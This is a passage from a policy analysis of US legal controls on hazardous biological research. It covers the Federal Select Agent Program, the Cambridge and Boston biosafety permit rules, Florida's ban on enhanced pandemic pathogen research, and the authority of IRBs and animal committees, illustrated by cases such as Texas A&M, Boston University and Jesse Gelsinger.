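| Revocations | 0 |
| Referrals for possible civil penalties | 1 |
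| Matters passed to the FBI | 14 |

About 17% of the registered organisations, or roughly 40, were commercial firms. The single referral for possible penalties concerned inventories and records. Since 2015, FSAP has referred between zero and seven organisations a year. Nine of the 14 FBI notices concerned losses, most of which were bookkeeping discrepancies.

FSAP takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may be right, since laboratories must stop work if they lose their registration and so have strong reasons to protect it. But the figures include only violations that someone noticed, and several of the cases described below were discovered late.

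Fines have been uncommon too. Gregory Demske, chief counsel to the health department's inspector general, told Congress in July 2015 that CDC had referred 68 cases to his office since the 2002 act. The office found violations in 30 of them, and violators paid about $2.4 million in total. Five federal bodies had received notices of violation, but no federal agency had paid a fine. An order to stop work is probably a more credible threat to a government laboratory than a fine.

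### Restricted experiments

The regulations forbid even registered entities to do a few kinds of work, called restricted experiments, unless FSAP approves the specific experiment. This requirement is the closest federal law comes to a general veto over a single hazardous experiment, because it applies to everyone, takes effect before the work begins and carries legal penalties.

The health department's rules list three classes of experiment. Broadly, they are making a listed agent resistant to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the resistance could compromise control of disease; making DNA that contains the genes for exceptionally potent listed toxins; and combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 in certain ways. The agriculture department has its own version of the resistance rule, which for plant diseases also covers resistance to chemicals.

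The scientist sends FSAP a written request with supporting scientific information, and FSAP replies with a written decision. FSAP can attach conditions to an approval and revoke it if the laboratory breaks the rules. Nobody may "possess products resulting from" an unapproved restricted experiment, so a scientist who runs one without approval commits a further violation by keeping the products.

Two of these classes closely resemble the drug-resistance and toxin experiments that need NIH's approval under the Guidelines. A university that wants to genetically engineer a new drug resistance into a listed bacterium may need permission from its IBC, the NIH Director and FSAP. The Guidelines and the FSAP rules differ in who must seek approval and in the consequences of not seeking it.

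| | NIH approval | FSAP approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Institutions with NIH support for recombinant research | Everyone |
| Drug resistance | Any microbe, if the work involves recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids | Listed agents only, but by any technique |
| Potent toxins | Any toxin above a set potency | Listed toxins above the same potency, which at present means only botulinum neurotoxin |
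| Combined coronaviruses | No separate class | Approval required for specified combinations |
| Public notice | Yes for drug resistance, no for toxins | Not required |
| Possible sanctions | Loss of NIH funding, or a requirement that NIH approve other projects in advance | Suspension or revocation, fines, and prosecution for some offences |

NIH's approval requirement covers more microbes, while FSAP's covers more people and techniques. A company without NIH money could give an unlisted bacterium a new drug resistance without asking either agency. For a listed bacterium, the company would need FSAP's approval even if it used no genetic engineering.

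The grounds for refusal also differ. The NIH Director must judge drug-resistance work by its risk to health and the environment, but the restricted-experiment rule sets no test. FSAP can apparently refuse a well-contained experiment because its product would be too dangerous to create, although it would still need a reason it could defend in court. The statute provides for review within the department when FSAP denies registration or access, but it does not mention restricted experiments, so a scientist whose experiment is refused might have to go straight to court.

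A case at the University of Wisconsin–Madison involved both sets of rules. Without the necessary federal approvals, members of veterinary researcher Gary Splitter's laboratory created drug-resistant strains of *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a lingering fever in people and miscarriages in livestock. Splitter said he had not known about the work. The case became public in 2010. The university paid a $40,000 federal penalty and barred Splitter from its laboratories for five years. The penalty was small for a large university, but it did not depend on a funding agency's willingness to withhold grants.

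Both requests FSAP approved in 2024 involved engineered versions of botulinum neurotoxin, which has medical uses and a history as a weapon. Two approvals are too few to show how FSAP handles proposals it objects to. It did refuse a different kind of request that year, to exclude a weakened strain of African swine fever virus from the rules.

NIH's August 2026 draft policy would drop NIH's own approval requirement for drug-resistance and toxin work. FSAP's requirement would remain, because NIH cannot repeal a regulation issued under another department's or agency's statutory powers.

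### The coronavirus rule of 2021

FSAP can extend its veto without a new act of Congress. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) listed the virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak but had no entry for combinations of coronaviruses. FSAP did not list SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, when it appeared. Thousands of laboratories needed to handle the virus to develop tests, vaccines and treatments, and it was soon circulating almost everywhere.

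Combining SARS-CoV with SARS-CoV-2 raised a different concern, because the resulting virus might spread as easily as SARS-CoV-2 and be as lethal as SARS-CoV. On 17 November 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services published an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, without prior public comment. The rule added to the select agent list any virus made by deliberately putting genes for SARS-CoV's disease-causing features into SARS-CoV-2. It also made creating such a virus a restricted experiment.

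The restriction also covers moving the corresponding genes from SARS-CoV-2 into the older SARS virus. This required no new entry because the list already covered genetically modified forms of the older virus. From that day, a private company needed federal approval to make either kind of combination.

The department acted nearly two years after scientists identified SARS-CoV-2, but far more quickly than Congress usually passes a statute. By skipping prior comment, it avoided giving laboratories time to rush into the experiments. The rule was also narrow and did not cover combinations of two SARS-CoV-2 variants, such as the one Boston University researchers made in an experiment that drew public attention in 2022.

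### Texas A&M University

The most prominent example of FSAP's power to stop work came in 2007, at Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there had caught *Brucella* in February 2006 while cleaning a chamber for experiments with airborne microbes, and doctors diagnosed the infection that April. The regulations required the university to report the exposure immediately, but it did not tell CDC for another year. It also failed to report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever.

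The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, exposed the cases through public-records requests. CDC ordered the university to stop its *Brucella* work in April 2007 and suspended all its research with select agents on 30 June. Inspectors who looked more closely that summer found unapproved experiments, missing samples and workers without authorised access.

In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in FSAP's history. CDC later lifted the suspension, and select agent research resumed after the university overhauled its safety programme.

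The suspension extended to research unrelated to the original accident, and no dean or university president could overrule it. CDC did not need to act through a grant, as NIH had in the Cline case, or wait for a court.

But FSAP used its power only after the worker had fallen ill, and CDC's routine inspections had not uncovered the infection. A suspension can prevent the next experiment, but it is not advance review of the one that went wrong. FSAP relied on the university to report its own accidents, much as NIH relies on institutions to report violations of the Guidelines.

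### Where the power stops

FSAP has authority only over the agents on its list. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after being infected in his laboratory with a weakened strain of the plague bacterium. FSAP had no control over the work because the strain was excluded from the select agent rules. It was excluded because scientists considered it harmless to healthy people, which was a reasonable decision on the evidence available. Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that caused iron to build up in his body, and this probably allowed the weakened bacterium to grow.

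Regulators can also remove agents from the list. An agriculture department rule published on 17 December 2024 removed several, including three species of *Brucella*, effective 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024) links the change to the regular review that the 2002 act requires. The health department's regulations no longer list the three species either. In 2024, they were the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC.

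Researchers and livestock groups had argued for years that the security rules made it too hard to develop better *Brucella* vaccines for cattle and wildlife. In 2018 Congress told the agriculture department to weigh such harm to research when deciding what to list. The removal may well be sensible, since the disease is treatable and rarely passes between people, but it means that the *Brucella* work in the Wisconsin and Texas cases would no longer come under FSAP. A university with NIH support for recombinant research would still need the NIH Director's approval to engineer such drug resistance into *Brucella*, while a company without NIH money would need no approval under either set of rules.

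Many worrying experiments with listed agents are not restricted experiments. For example, the three classes do not include work intended to make a virus spread more easily between people. A laboratory would need a registration that covered this work, and FSAP might question an amendment that proposed it, but no rule requires a separate decision on the experiment. In early 2024 the agriculture department invited comments on proposed changes that included a new requirement related to restricted experiments. As of August 2026, the health department's list of restricted experiments in the eCFR had not changed since the coronavirus rule. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would put a wider range of experiments under statutory review.

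The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2017 that FSAP was not fully independent because CDC and APHIS both regulate laboratories and run their own. GAO also found that inspectors might not be focusing on the riskiest activities, partly because FSAP had not formally identified those activities. Some laboratory staff and other experts thought inspectors spent too much time checking inventories. Inventory checks can help detect theft, but they are a poor way to find unsafe procedures, and microbes that can multiply are difficult to control by counting containers.

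The failures at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, gave these criticisms more weight. For more than a decade, Dugway sent other laboratories anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead. In 2015 a company that received one found live bacteria in it. Dugway was registered and subject to inspection, yet neither the Army nor FSAP had noticed that its method for killing the spores was unreliable.

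The health and agriculture departments agreed with GAO's recommendations. To reduce the conflict of interest, CDC and APHIS had already arranged to lead inspections of each other's laboratories. This is an improvement, although the two agencies may still hesitate to embarrass each other. The departments also tightened the rules on inactivating agents in January 2017. A laboratory must now confirm through testing that its inactivation method works, and the Responsible Official must investigate any failure.

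FSAP also cites faster reporting and its overall safety record. In June 2026 it reported that it had issued 164 final inspection reports during the previous year, in an average of 19 business days, and had met its target of 30 business days for 88% of them. Faster reports help laboratories correct problems sooner, but reporting speed does not measure how many problems inspectors miss.

According to the 2024 annual report, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since FSAP began in 2003 and has caused no reported illness among the general public. This record is reassuring about containment, but it omits Casadaban's death because his strain was excluded. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after possible exposures in 2024, 876 were at unregistered organisations. Many such exposures happen when a hospital or diagnostic laboratory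 tests a sample without knowing what it contains. The law exempts these laboratories from registration if they report the agent and then transfer or destroy it, because a hospital cannot get approval before a patient arrives with an unknown infection.

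## City and state laws on biological research

The private company in the opening example would need a city permit to engineer its bacterium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, even though neither the NIH Guidelines nor FSAP binds it. Unlike the federal government, states have a general power to protect public health, and Massachusetts lets its cities and towns use that power. A city there can require everyone within its limits to take the precautions that NIH makes a condition of its grants.

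### How Cambridge turned the Guidelines into law

In 1976 Harvard University planned a new genetic engineering laboratory at the second-highest of the four containment levels then in use. Some of its biologists objected, and a local newspaper reported the dispute in June, the same month that NIH issued its Guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had a long record of conflict with Harvard, called public hearings. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the local rules, argues that scientists had treated the risk as something for experts to manage inside laboratories, but Vellucci's hearings recast it as a danger to the neighbours, which brought it under the city's existing health powers.

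The city council imposed a moratorium on recombinant DNA work and appointed a board of residents to assess the danger. The moratorium lasted three months according to Scheffler and six according to Cambridge Day (2026), so the council may have extended it. The board included a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. After hearing scientists on both sides, the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the Guidelines, with some extra precautions.

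The Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* in February 1977, by nine votes to none. The ordinance applied the NIH Guidelines to "all recombinant DNA experiments in the City of Cambridge" and did not mention who funded them. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The ordinance was also stricter than the Guidelines. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and required laboratories to monitor their workers' health. If NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to his provost that the city had forbidden work that NIH allowed.

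### Biogen and the 1981 extension

The 1977 ordinance already covered companies, but the council had written it with university experiments in mind. The city then accidentally repealed it through another ordinance passed in 1978. The mistake came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a young biotechnology firm, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. In the meantime, the Guidelines still applied to Harvard and MIT through their grants, but a company could have ignored them.

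Biogen wanted the city to restore the rules. It planned to make drugs in far larger vats than university scientists used, and it wanted to know the terms before it spent millions of dollars on a building. It accepted inspections and fees but opposed a full annual review of its permit, which might have closed a finished plant. In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance 8 to 1, with Vellucci against. The ordinance covered large-scale commercial work, required annual inspections and made the laboratories pay for enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

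In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating with the city over a pilot plant, one of its technicians accidentally poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the bacteria were not dangerous, but its president still had to sample water from the sewers and answer officials' questions, neither of which NIH could have demanded of the private firm.

### What a Cambridge permit requires today

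The City of Cambridge's current ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), requires any person or organisation that wants to use recombinant DNA to get an annual permit from the health commissioner, with the approval of the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2009) added a permit requirement for select agents and other high-risk microbes, including unengineered ones. Permit holders must agree to follow the Guidelines, allow inspections and have an IBC that includes community members.

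The Cambridge ordinance gives a company's IBC legal protection that a voluntary committee lacks. It makes the IBC "the final arbiter within an institution", so managers who started an experiment the committee had refused would put the company's permit at risk. A Cambridge company would presumably have to apply through NIH's voluntary scheme for the few experiments that also need NIH's own approval.

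The city mostly approves laboratories and leaves individual experiments to the IBCs. Under the Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Policies and Procedures* (2017), an applicant presents its plans at a committee meeting and receives a site visit before work begins. The committee's *Agenda* (2026) scheduled the start-up Deliverome Bio to present its plans on 11 June, and the company was inspected on 11 August. Each year, a company with a permit sends the city its IBC's minutes and summaries of approved projects.

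A permit holder must amend its permit before first working with a microbe in either of NIH's two highest risk groups. It must also give the city 30 days' notice of any work that needs biosafety level 3 or involves a select agent. The committee can ask questions during the notice period, but under the procedures the work can then begin without a separate vote.

The fine is now $300 per violation per day, or about $110,000 for a violation that lasts a year, which a large drug company could easily afford. Closure is the more serious threat. The commissioner can shut a laboratory immediately if a violation poses a severe threat to public health, and can suspend or revoke a permit for lesser violations after a hearing.

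### The city's power in court

In 1984 Cambridge's health commissioner banned the testing and storage of five chemical warfare agents anywhere in the city. Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, was studying them under contract to the Department of Defense, in a laboratory that met federal and state standards. The firm sued, arguing that a city had no authority to obstruct federal defense research.

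The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985), with one justice dissenting. The majority found no clear conflict with federal law and considered any effect on national defence speculative. It also held that the commissioner could issue a general health regulation without a prior hearing or formal findings. The firm told The Harvard Crimson that it would comply.

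The city had gone further than an IBC normally can. The city's scientific advisers had concluded that this research was "inappropriate" in a densely populated area, however well the laboratory contained the chemicals. The ruling gives Massachusetts cities a strong basis for similar decisions about biology, but the court was interpreting a Massachusetts statute, so the ruling does not bind courts in other states. Congress could also override local rules by passing a law that clearly conflicted with them.

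### Boston's approval of individual projects

Boston passed its first recombinant DNA ordinance in 1981 and adopted broader laboratory rules in 2006. In 2019 it amended those rules, lifting a ban on recombinant research at biosafety level 4 (Muchohi, 2019). The amended rules, the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulations* (2019), are less restrictive than Cambridge's in some respects, but they give the city a role in decisions about specific high-containment projects.

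| | Cambridge | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a permit | Anyone using recombinant DNA, select agents or other high-risk microbes | Anyone working at level 3 or 4, or using recombinant DNA at level 2 or above |
| New project at level 3 | 30 days' notice to the city | Approval by the health commission's executive director |
| New project at level 4 | Banned | Review by a city committee, then approval by the executive director |

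In Boston, scientists must file the details of a level 3 or 4 project at least 30 days before they start. The city's decision applies to public and private laboratories, whoever pays for the research, and the laboratory's managers cannot reverse it. The city therefore has a veto in the sense used here, although a "project" can include several experiments under one PI. The bacterium in the opening example would normally need only level 2, so a company in Boston would need a permit for its laboratory, but its own IBC would approve the experiment.

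The Boston Public Health Commission can inspect a laboratory without warning and suspend its permit if the staff refuse access. Boston also prohibits classified research on high-risk agents because secrecy would keep the commission from knowing everything about the work. An institution that does level 3 or 4 research must open at least one IBC meeting a year to the public. Boston University's *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) record one of these meetings, which a city official attended. The university runs the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories, a high-containment centre that neighbours' opposition delayed for years. The commission made the university's level 4 permit conditional on giving the City Council 30 days' notice of each new level 4 project.

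### The Boston University dispute of 2022

In October 2022, scientists at that centre posted a paper about a virus that combined parts of the original SARS-CoV-2 and its Omicron variant. A British newspaper claimed they had created a deadly new strain of COVID-19. The university replied that the combined virus was less dangerous than the original, and CBS News reported that it killed 80% of infected mice, compared with 100% for the original. But it was deadlier in mice than Omicron, so whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depended on which virus it was compared with.

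Boston University's IBC and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the research, according to the university's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain*. The scientists needed the city's approval because they worked at biosafety level 3 (Gillum and Vogel 2022). A commission spokesperson said it had approved a protocol that the scientists submitted in March 2020, according to a CBS News report quoted by Legal Insurrection (2022). Omicron was not identified until November 2021, so unless the researchers later amended their protocol, the city must have approved a broad plan for coronavirus research before anyone could have proposed this experiment with Omicron. After the story broke, the commission reviewed its files to check that the work had followed the protocol.

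Emily Erbelding, of the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research, had a different complaint, that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency first. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* explains that the federal policy then in force required extra review of research with health department funding if scientists could reasonably expect it to make a potential pandemic pathogen more virulent or transmissible. The paper on the experiments acknowledged NIH grants, so NIH had reason to ask whether the policy applied.

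The laboratory's director, Ronald Corley, said the laboratory did not have to clear the study with NIH because the university had paid for the research itself (Branswell 2022, *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH*). NIH wrote to the university about the funding on 20 October. Five days later, Waters (2022), the university's head of research, replied that the paper should not have cited three of its five NIH grants because the study neither arose from them nor fell within their scope. The other two had funded laboratory instruments, and she considered it right to acknowledge them.

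NIH and the university were therefore arguing partly about what counts as funding an experiment. If a grant for shared equipment counts, few projects at a large research university are wholly privately funded. If only a grant for the specific project counts, a university can avoid the federal review by paying the direct costs itself. The guidance was also open to dispute on timing, since Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that officials did not generally apply it to experiments that scientists conceived after receiving a grant. Corley called it "a murky world", according to Offord in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

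The funding source did not affect the IBC's review or the city's. FSAP's coronavirus rule did not apply to this combination, so the city's health commission was the only government body whose approval the scientists clearly needed.

The outcome of the federal inquiry is hard to establish. NIH does not seem to have publicised a finding on whether the university complied with the policy. Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* says the agency's questions about the citations were unrelated to safety, and records a promise to give researchers clearer advice on acknowledging grants.

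### Florida's ban

A Florida statute in force since May 2023 bans any research "reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The Florida Senate's *Enhanced potential pandemic pathogen research prohibited* (2023) defines this as, roughly, a highly transmissible and highly virulent microbe that results from increasing a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. Field (2023) reported that Governor Ron DeSantis called Florida the first state to ban such work.

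The ban is stricter on paper than Boston's permit system because it allows no permits or waivers, but it creates no body to review experiments before they start. The scientist and the scientist's employer must judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably likely", and informed people could disagree about that in a case like Boston University's. Because nobody can give a binding answer, a cautious university might abandon a lawful project. A reckless laboratory could also start a prohibited experiment without anyone in government knowing.

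Florida's health department can go to court to stop a violation, but it first has to learn of the work. The statute requires disclosure only from researchers who apply for state or local funding, so a privately funded laboratory does not have to disclose anything. Applicants must state whether their project meets the definition of the banned research, and one who truthfully answered "yes" would in effect admit that the project is illegal. The section itself sets no fine or prison term.

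The ban also covers research that a federal or state agency has found to create such a pathogen. A federal reviewer's finding could therefore make a project illegal in Florida even if the federal government was willing to fund it. Projects funded or conducted before 11 May 2023 are exempt.

The Florida Senate still listed the ban in the 2024 statutes, and FindLaw's copy of the main prohibition had the same wording in mid-2026. The campaign group Biosafety Now, which published *Prohibit "gain-of-function" research that creates enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, promotes the law as a model for other states. A state that copied it would still need a way to discover prohibited experiments before they began.

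### Relocation and the spread of local rules

A city's authority ends at its boundary, so a company that dislikes the rules can move. The California firm Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville because it expected regulation in neighbouring Berkeley. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and one of Biogen's founders, took some of his gene-cloning work to Britain to avoid delays in Cambridge.

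The biotechnology industry stayed in Cambridge despite the city's strict rules. An investor suggested neighbouring cities to Biogen, but the company chose Cambridge to be near Harvard and MIT and because the city had already settled its political fight. The Genetics Institute tried Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a meeting about the plan, the city refused a permit and considered a ban, and the firm eventually settled in Cambridge. Banks and property developers also valued a predictable permit system because they were financing expensive buildings with few other uses.

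According to Scheffler, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. The state's biotechnology trade group had encouraged these rules by circulating a model ordinance and rating towns from bronze to platinum. When Lynn adopted its ordinance in 2022, a city lawyer called it an "extra layer" of local oversight (The Daily Item, *Lynn City Council approves rDNA policy*, 2022).

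This history is good evidence that ordinary biotechnology companies can operate under local permit requirements, but weaker evidence about what happens when a city would refuse the experiment. Biogen expected to get its permit, and being near MIT was worth some paperwork. A company whose main project was illegal in Cambridge would have much more reason to leave, and it might not need to go far. Cambridge bans Level 4 work, but a company could apply to do it across the river in Boston.

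### Inspectors and the federal text

Even within its boundaries, a city has limited means to monitor laboratories. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge. In July and August 2026, the Cambridge Biosafety Committee inspected four laboratories in person and three others through photographs that the companies submitted, according to its September *Agenda* (2026). It used photographs only for expansions or reactivations at existing sites, all at biosafety level 2. Day-to-day oversight depends on each company's IBC and on honest reporting.

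Local rules also depend on the NIH Guidelines, which cities do not control. Cambridge limits this dependence by keeping the version then in effect as city law if NIH abolishes the Guidelines. The Arlington Board of Health's *Biosafety and Recombinant DNA Regulations* (2012) contain a similar safeguard for a nearby town. Cambridge adopts NIH's amendments automatically unless the commissioner acts within 60 days.

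NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would replace the Guidelines, and it is unclear which of these provisions would then apply. If the new policy counts as an amendment or substitution, it could take effect in Cambridge if the city does not act within 60 days. If it counts as abolishing the Guidelines, the old text stays in force there, and a university could have to follow one set of rules for its permit and another for its grants. Boston's definition refers to the Guidelines "as amended" and has no provision for their abolition, so its health commission may need to rewrite the regulation. Either city could resolve the uncertainty by specifying which text laboratories must follow.

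## Human-subject and animal committees, which have both legal bases

Cambridge's ordinance gives legal force to committees that companies and universities run themselves. Federal law does the same for institutional review boards (IRBs), which review research on people, and for institutional animal care and use committees (animal committees). Each kind of committee works under two sets of federal rules, one that depends on public funding and one that applies regardless of who pays. Because the committees do much the same job under both, comparing the two is a good way to see what the legal basis changes.

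The opening example involved neither people nor animals, so no such committee would review it. But suppose the private company now wants to test its engineered bacterium as a treatment for a bowel disease, first in animals and then in volunteers.

### Research on people

About twenty federal departments and agencies follow the Common Rule, a regulation covering research on people that they conduct or support. An institution promises in a written assurance to follow the rule, and an IRB must approve covered research before it begins, except for some low-risk studies. Congress first required review boards for health department research grants in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Common Rule therefore has a statutory basis, but it is still a funding condition because it does not bind a company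 that does no federally supported research.

This condition is narrower than the one in the NIH Guidelines, because a grant for one study on people does not automatically bring a university's privately funded studies under the Common Rule. Many universities review those studies anyway, and Maryland requires all research on people in the state to meet the federal standard.

According to Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, an agency can fund a project before an IRB approves it if the plans for involving human subjects are still indefinite. The researchers may not involve anyone until an IRB approves the project and the institution certifies the approval to the agency. If a project that began without human subjects later adds them, the agency must also approve the change.

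The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules under the federal statute on food, drugs and medical devices. They apply to tests of products that FDA regulates, regardless of who funds them. The private company would have to send FDA an application describing the bacterium, the earlier tests and the planned trial, then wait 30 days. FDA can block the trial during that time, or stop it later, with an order called a clinical hold. The company would also need an IRB's approval, even if it has never received a federal grant.

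A private experiment on people that involves no regulated product may fall outside both sets of rules. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether this affected the emotions they expressed. The journal that published the results in 2014 later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

The sanctions also differ. HHS, the health department, lists letters sent to four universities between 2013 and 2020 about research that went ahead without proper IRB review or approval. It can also impose much harsher sanctions. In July 2001, about seven weeks after Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the department suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people. It let much of the work resume within days, but the suspension shows that a funding condition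 can stop research quickly when an institution depends on the money.

FDA can stop a trial without withdrawing any funding. It can also bar an investigator from testing FDA-regulated products, reject a trial's data and refer serious violations for prosecution. For a company, having its data rejected may be the most persuasive threat, since it needs the data to sell the product.

### Research on animals

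The funding-based rules for animals are set by the policy of the Public Health Service (PHS), the group of federal health agencies that includes NIH. William & Mary's *IACUC Federal Regulations* summarises the policy as covering live vertebrates in any activity that these agencies support or conduct. Congress gave the policy a statutory basis in 1985, but, like the Common Rule, it applies through federal support.

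The Animal Welfare Act also covers private laboratories. The agriculture department enforces it through APHIS, which also helps run FSAP. But the Act does not cover rats, mice and birds bred for research, an exclusion that Congress wrote into the statute in 2002. Rats and mice make up the great majority of mammals in American laboratories. The Act also excludes fish, reptiles and amphibians, as well as farm animals in most agricultural research.

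The private company could therefore give its bacterium to laboratory-bred mice without an animal committee's approval, but it would need approval to use rabbits. The bacterium is equally hazardous to staff with either species. The university would need approval for both species if NIH paid for the tests.

| Rules | Trigger | Main omissions | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Federal support for research on people | Research without federal support | Suspension or loss of funding |
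| FDA rules | Testing a regulated product on people | Research without a regulated product | Clinical hold, disqualification, rejection of data, prosecution |
| PHS policy | PHS support for work with live vertebrates | Invertebrates, and work without PHS support | Suspension or loss of funding |
| Animal Welfare Act | Use of a covered species by a research facility | Laboratory-bred rats, mice and birds; cold-blooded animals; most farm animals in agricultural research | Fines and orders to stop violations |

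An animal committee often answers to both NIH and APHIS. *A Word from OLAW and APHIS* (Brown and Goldentyer, 2019) presents each agency's response to a scenario in which a committee had renewed approval for surgery on a macaque without the pain relief that the veterinarian recommended. NIH's animal welfare office (OLAW) considered the approval a direct conflict with PHS policy. So a committee's approval does not protect a project if the committee itself has broken the rules.

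### Why a dean cannot reverse a refusal

An institution can always decline to host a study that its IRB has approved, perhaps because the study is too expensive or might embarrass the institution. But under FDA's rule, *Review by institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". The Common Rule has the same provision. HHS's *Inadequate IRB Records* notes that an IRB must have authority to suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from the IRB's requirements or a study causes unexpected serious harm.

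The Animal Welfare Act regulations contain a nearly identical rule, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* sets out the procedure. If the committee withholds approval, it must give its reasons in writing and let the PI respond. It may then reconsider, but the decision remains the committee's. The committee can also vote to suspend a project that departs from the approved plan, which requires a majority at a meeting with a quorum. After a suspension, a senior official must review the reasons with the committee, take corrective action and report to APHIS and any federal agency funding the work.

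The animal committee does all this "as an agent of the research facility". The facility's chief executive appoints at least three members, including a veterinarian and one person with no other tie to the facility. None needs to be a government employee, yet the committee's veto is backed by statute. If a private company's committee refuses an experiment on rabbits, the company cannot lawfully carry it out, and the agriculture department can fine it for doing so anyway. Congress set the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation for each day it continues, and agencies have since raised it for inflation.

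IRBs can be even further from government. FDA allows commercial boards, which charge companies for reviews, to approve trials. By 2021 these boards were reviewing about half of the drug research under FDA applications, according to a 2023 GAO report. Critics worry that a board that depends on clients' fees will be reluctant to reject their trials, although university boards face a similar conflict because their universities want research income.

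A company can also take a refused study to another board. In 2002 FDA considered requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews to any new board, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little evidence that such switching was widespread. A single IRB's veto over a commercial trial is therefore weaker than it appears in the regulation. Although the company cannot overrule the board, it may find another that will approve the study. It cannot avoid an FDA hold this way.

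The statutory basis also gives neither kind of committee unlimited grounds for refusal. An IRB can consider whether the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, so it can weigh scientific value more directly than an IBC can. But under both the Common Rule and FDA's rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as a research risk. An IRB that judged a study acceptably safe for volunteers would therefore have no clear ground to refuse it over possible misuse of the results.

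Animal committees review the care and use of animals, including pain relief, alternatives to painful procedures and the number of animals. The regulations do not generally let them set standards for research design. If the company treated the rabbits properly but its experiment could help someone make a dangerous microbe, the committee would have no clear basis under these rules for stopping it.

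### The missing rule for biosafety committees

The NIH Guidelines have no matching sentence about officials, but a dean who let a PI start without the IBC's approval would breach the university's grant terms. NIH makes the institution "ultimately responsible" for its IBC's effectiveness. An official trying to pressure a committee could cite that responsibility, and the committee would have to infer its independence from the rules on prior approval.

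The draft policy of August 2026 leaves this unchanged. In the accompanying notice, NIH calls IBCs, IRBs and animal committees "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight and says it wants to treat them more consistently. But the draft does not expressly forbid officials to approve work an IBC has refused, and it does not expressly empower an IBC to suspend work it has already approved. NIH could add both provisions in a few sentences, which would answer part of ABSA International's complaint about unclear authority.

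NIH comes closer to such a rule when an outside organisation runs the IBC. Under NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs*, someone at the institution must have the authority and responsibility to carry out the committee's directives. NIH's 2011 guidance also asked the institution to state that it accepted the outside committee's authority. These measures address the risk that an outside committee might have nobody on site to enforce its decisions.

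Some universities have adopted the missing rule themselves. The University of Alabama's *Institutional Biosafety Committee* page forbids faculty, staff and administrators to "coerce, intimidate, retaliate, direct, pressure, or override" the committee's members or decisions. Anyone who tries may lose research privileges. Faculty members on the committee must also hold tenure, which makes it harder for the university to punish them for an unpopular vote. This is probably better protection than many IBCs have, but the university could change the policy.

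### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver cannot properly remove ammonia from the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial tested whether an altered cold virus could safely carry a working gene into the liver. It was not designed to cure him. Doctors infused the virus on 13 September 1999, and he suffered a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

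NIH's funding terms and FDA law both applied to the trial. The university received NIH support, so the Guidelines required approval from its IBC, submission of the trial plan to NIH and prompt reports to NIH of serious harm to participants. FDA law required an application to the agency, IRB approval and informed consent. The investigators also had to follow the trial plan and report serious side effects to FDA. Because NIH helped fund the trial, the Common Rule also required IRB approval and consent.

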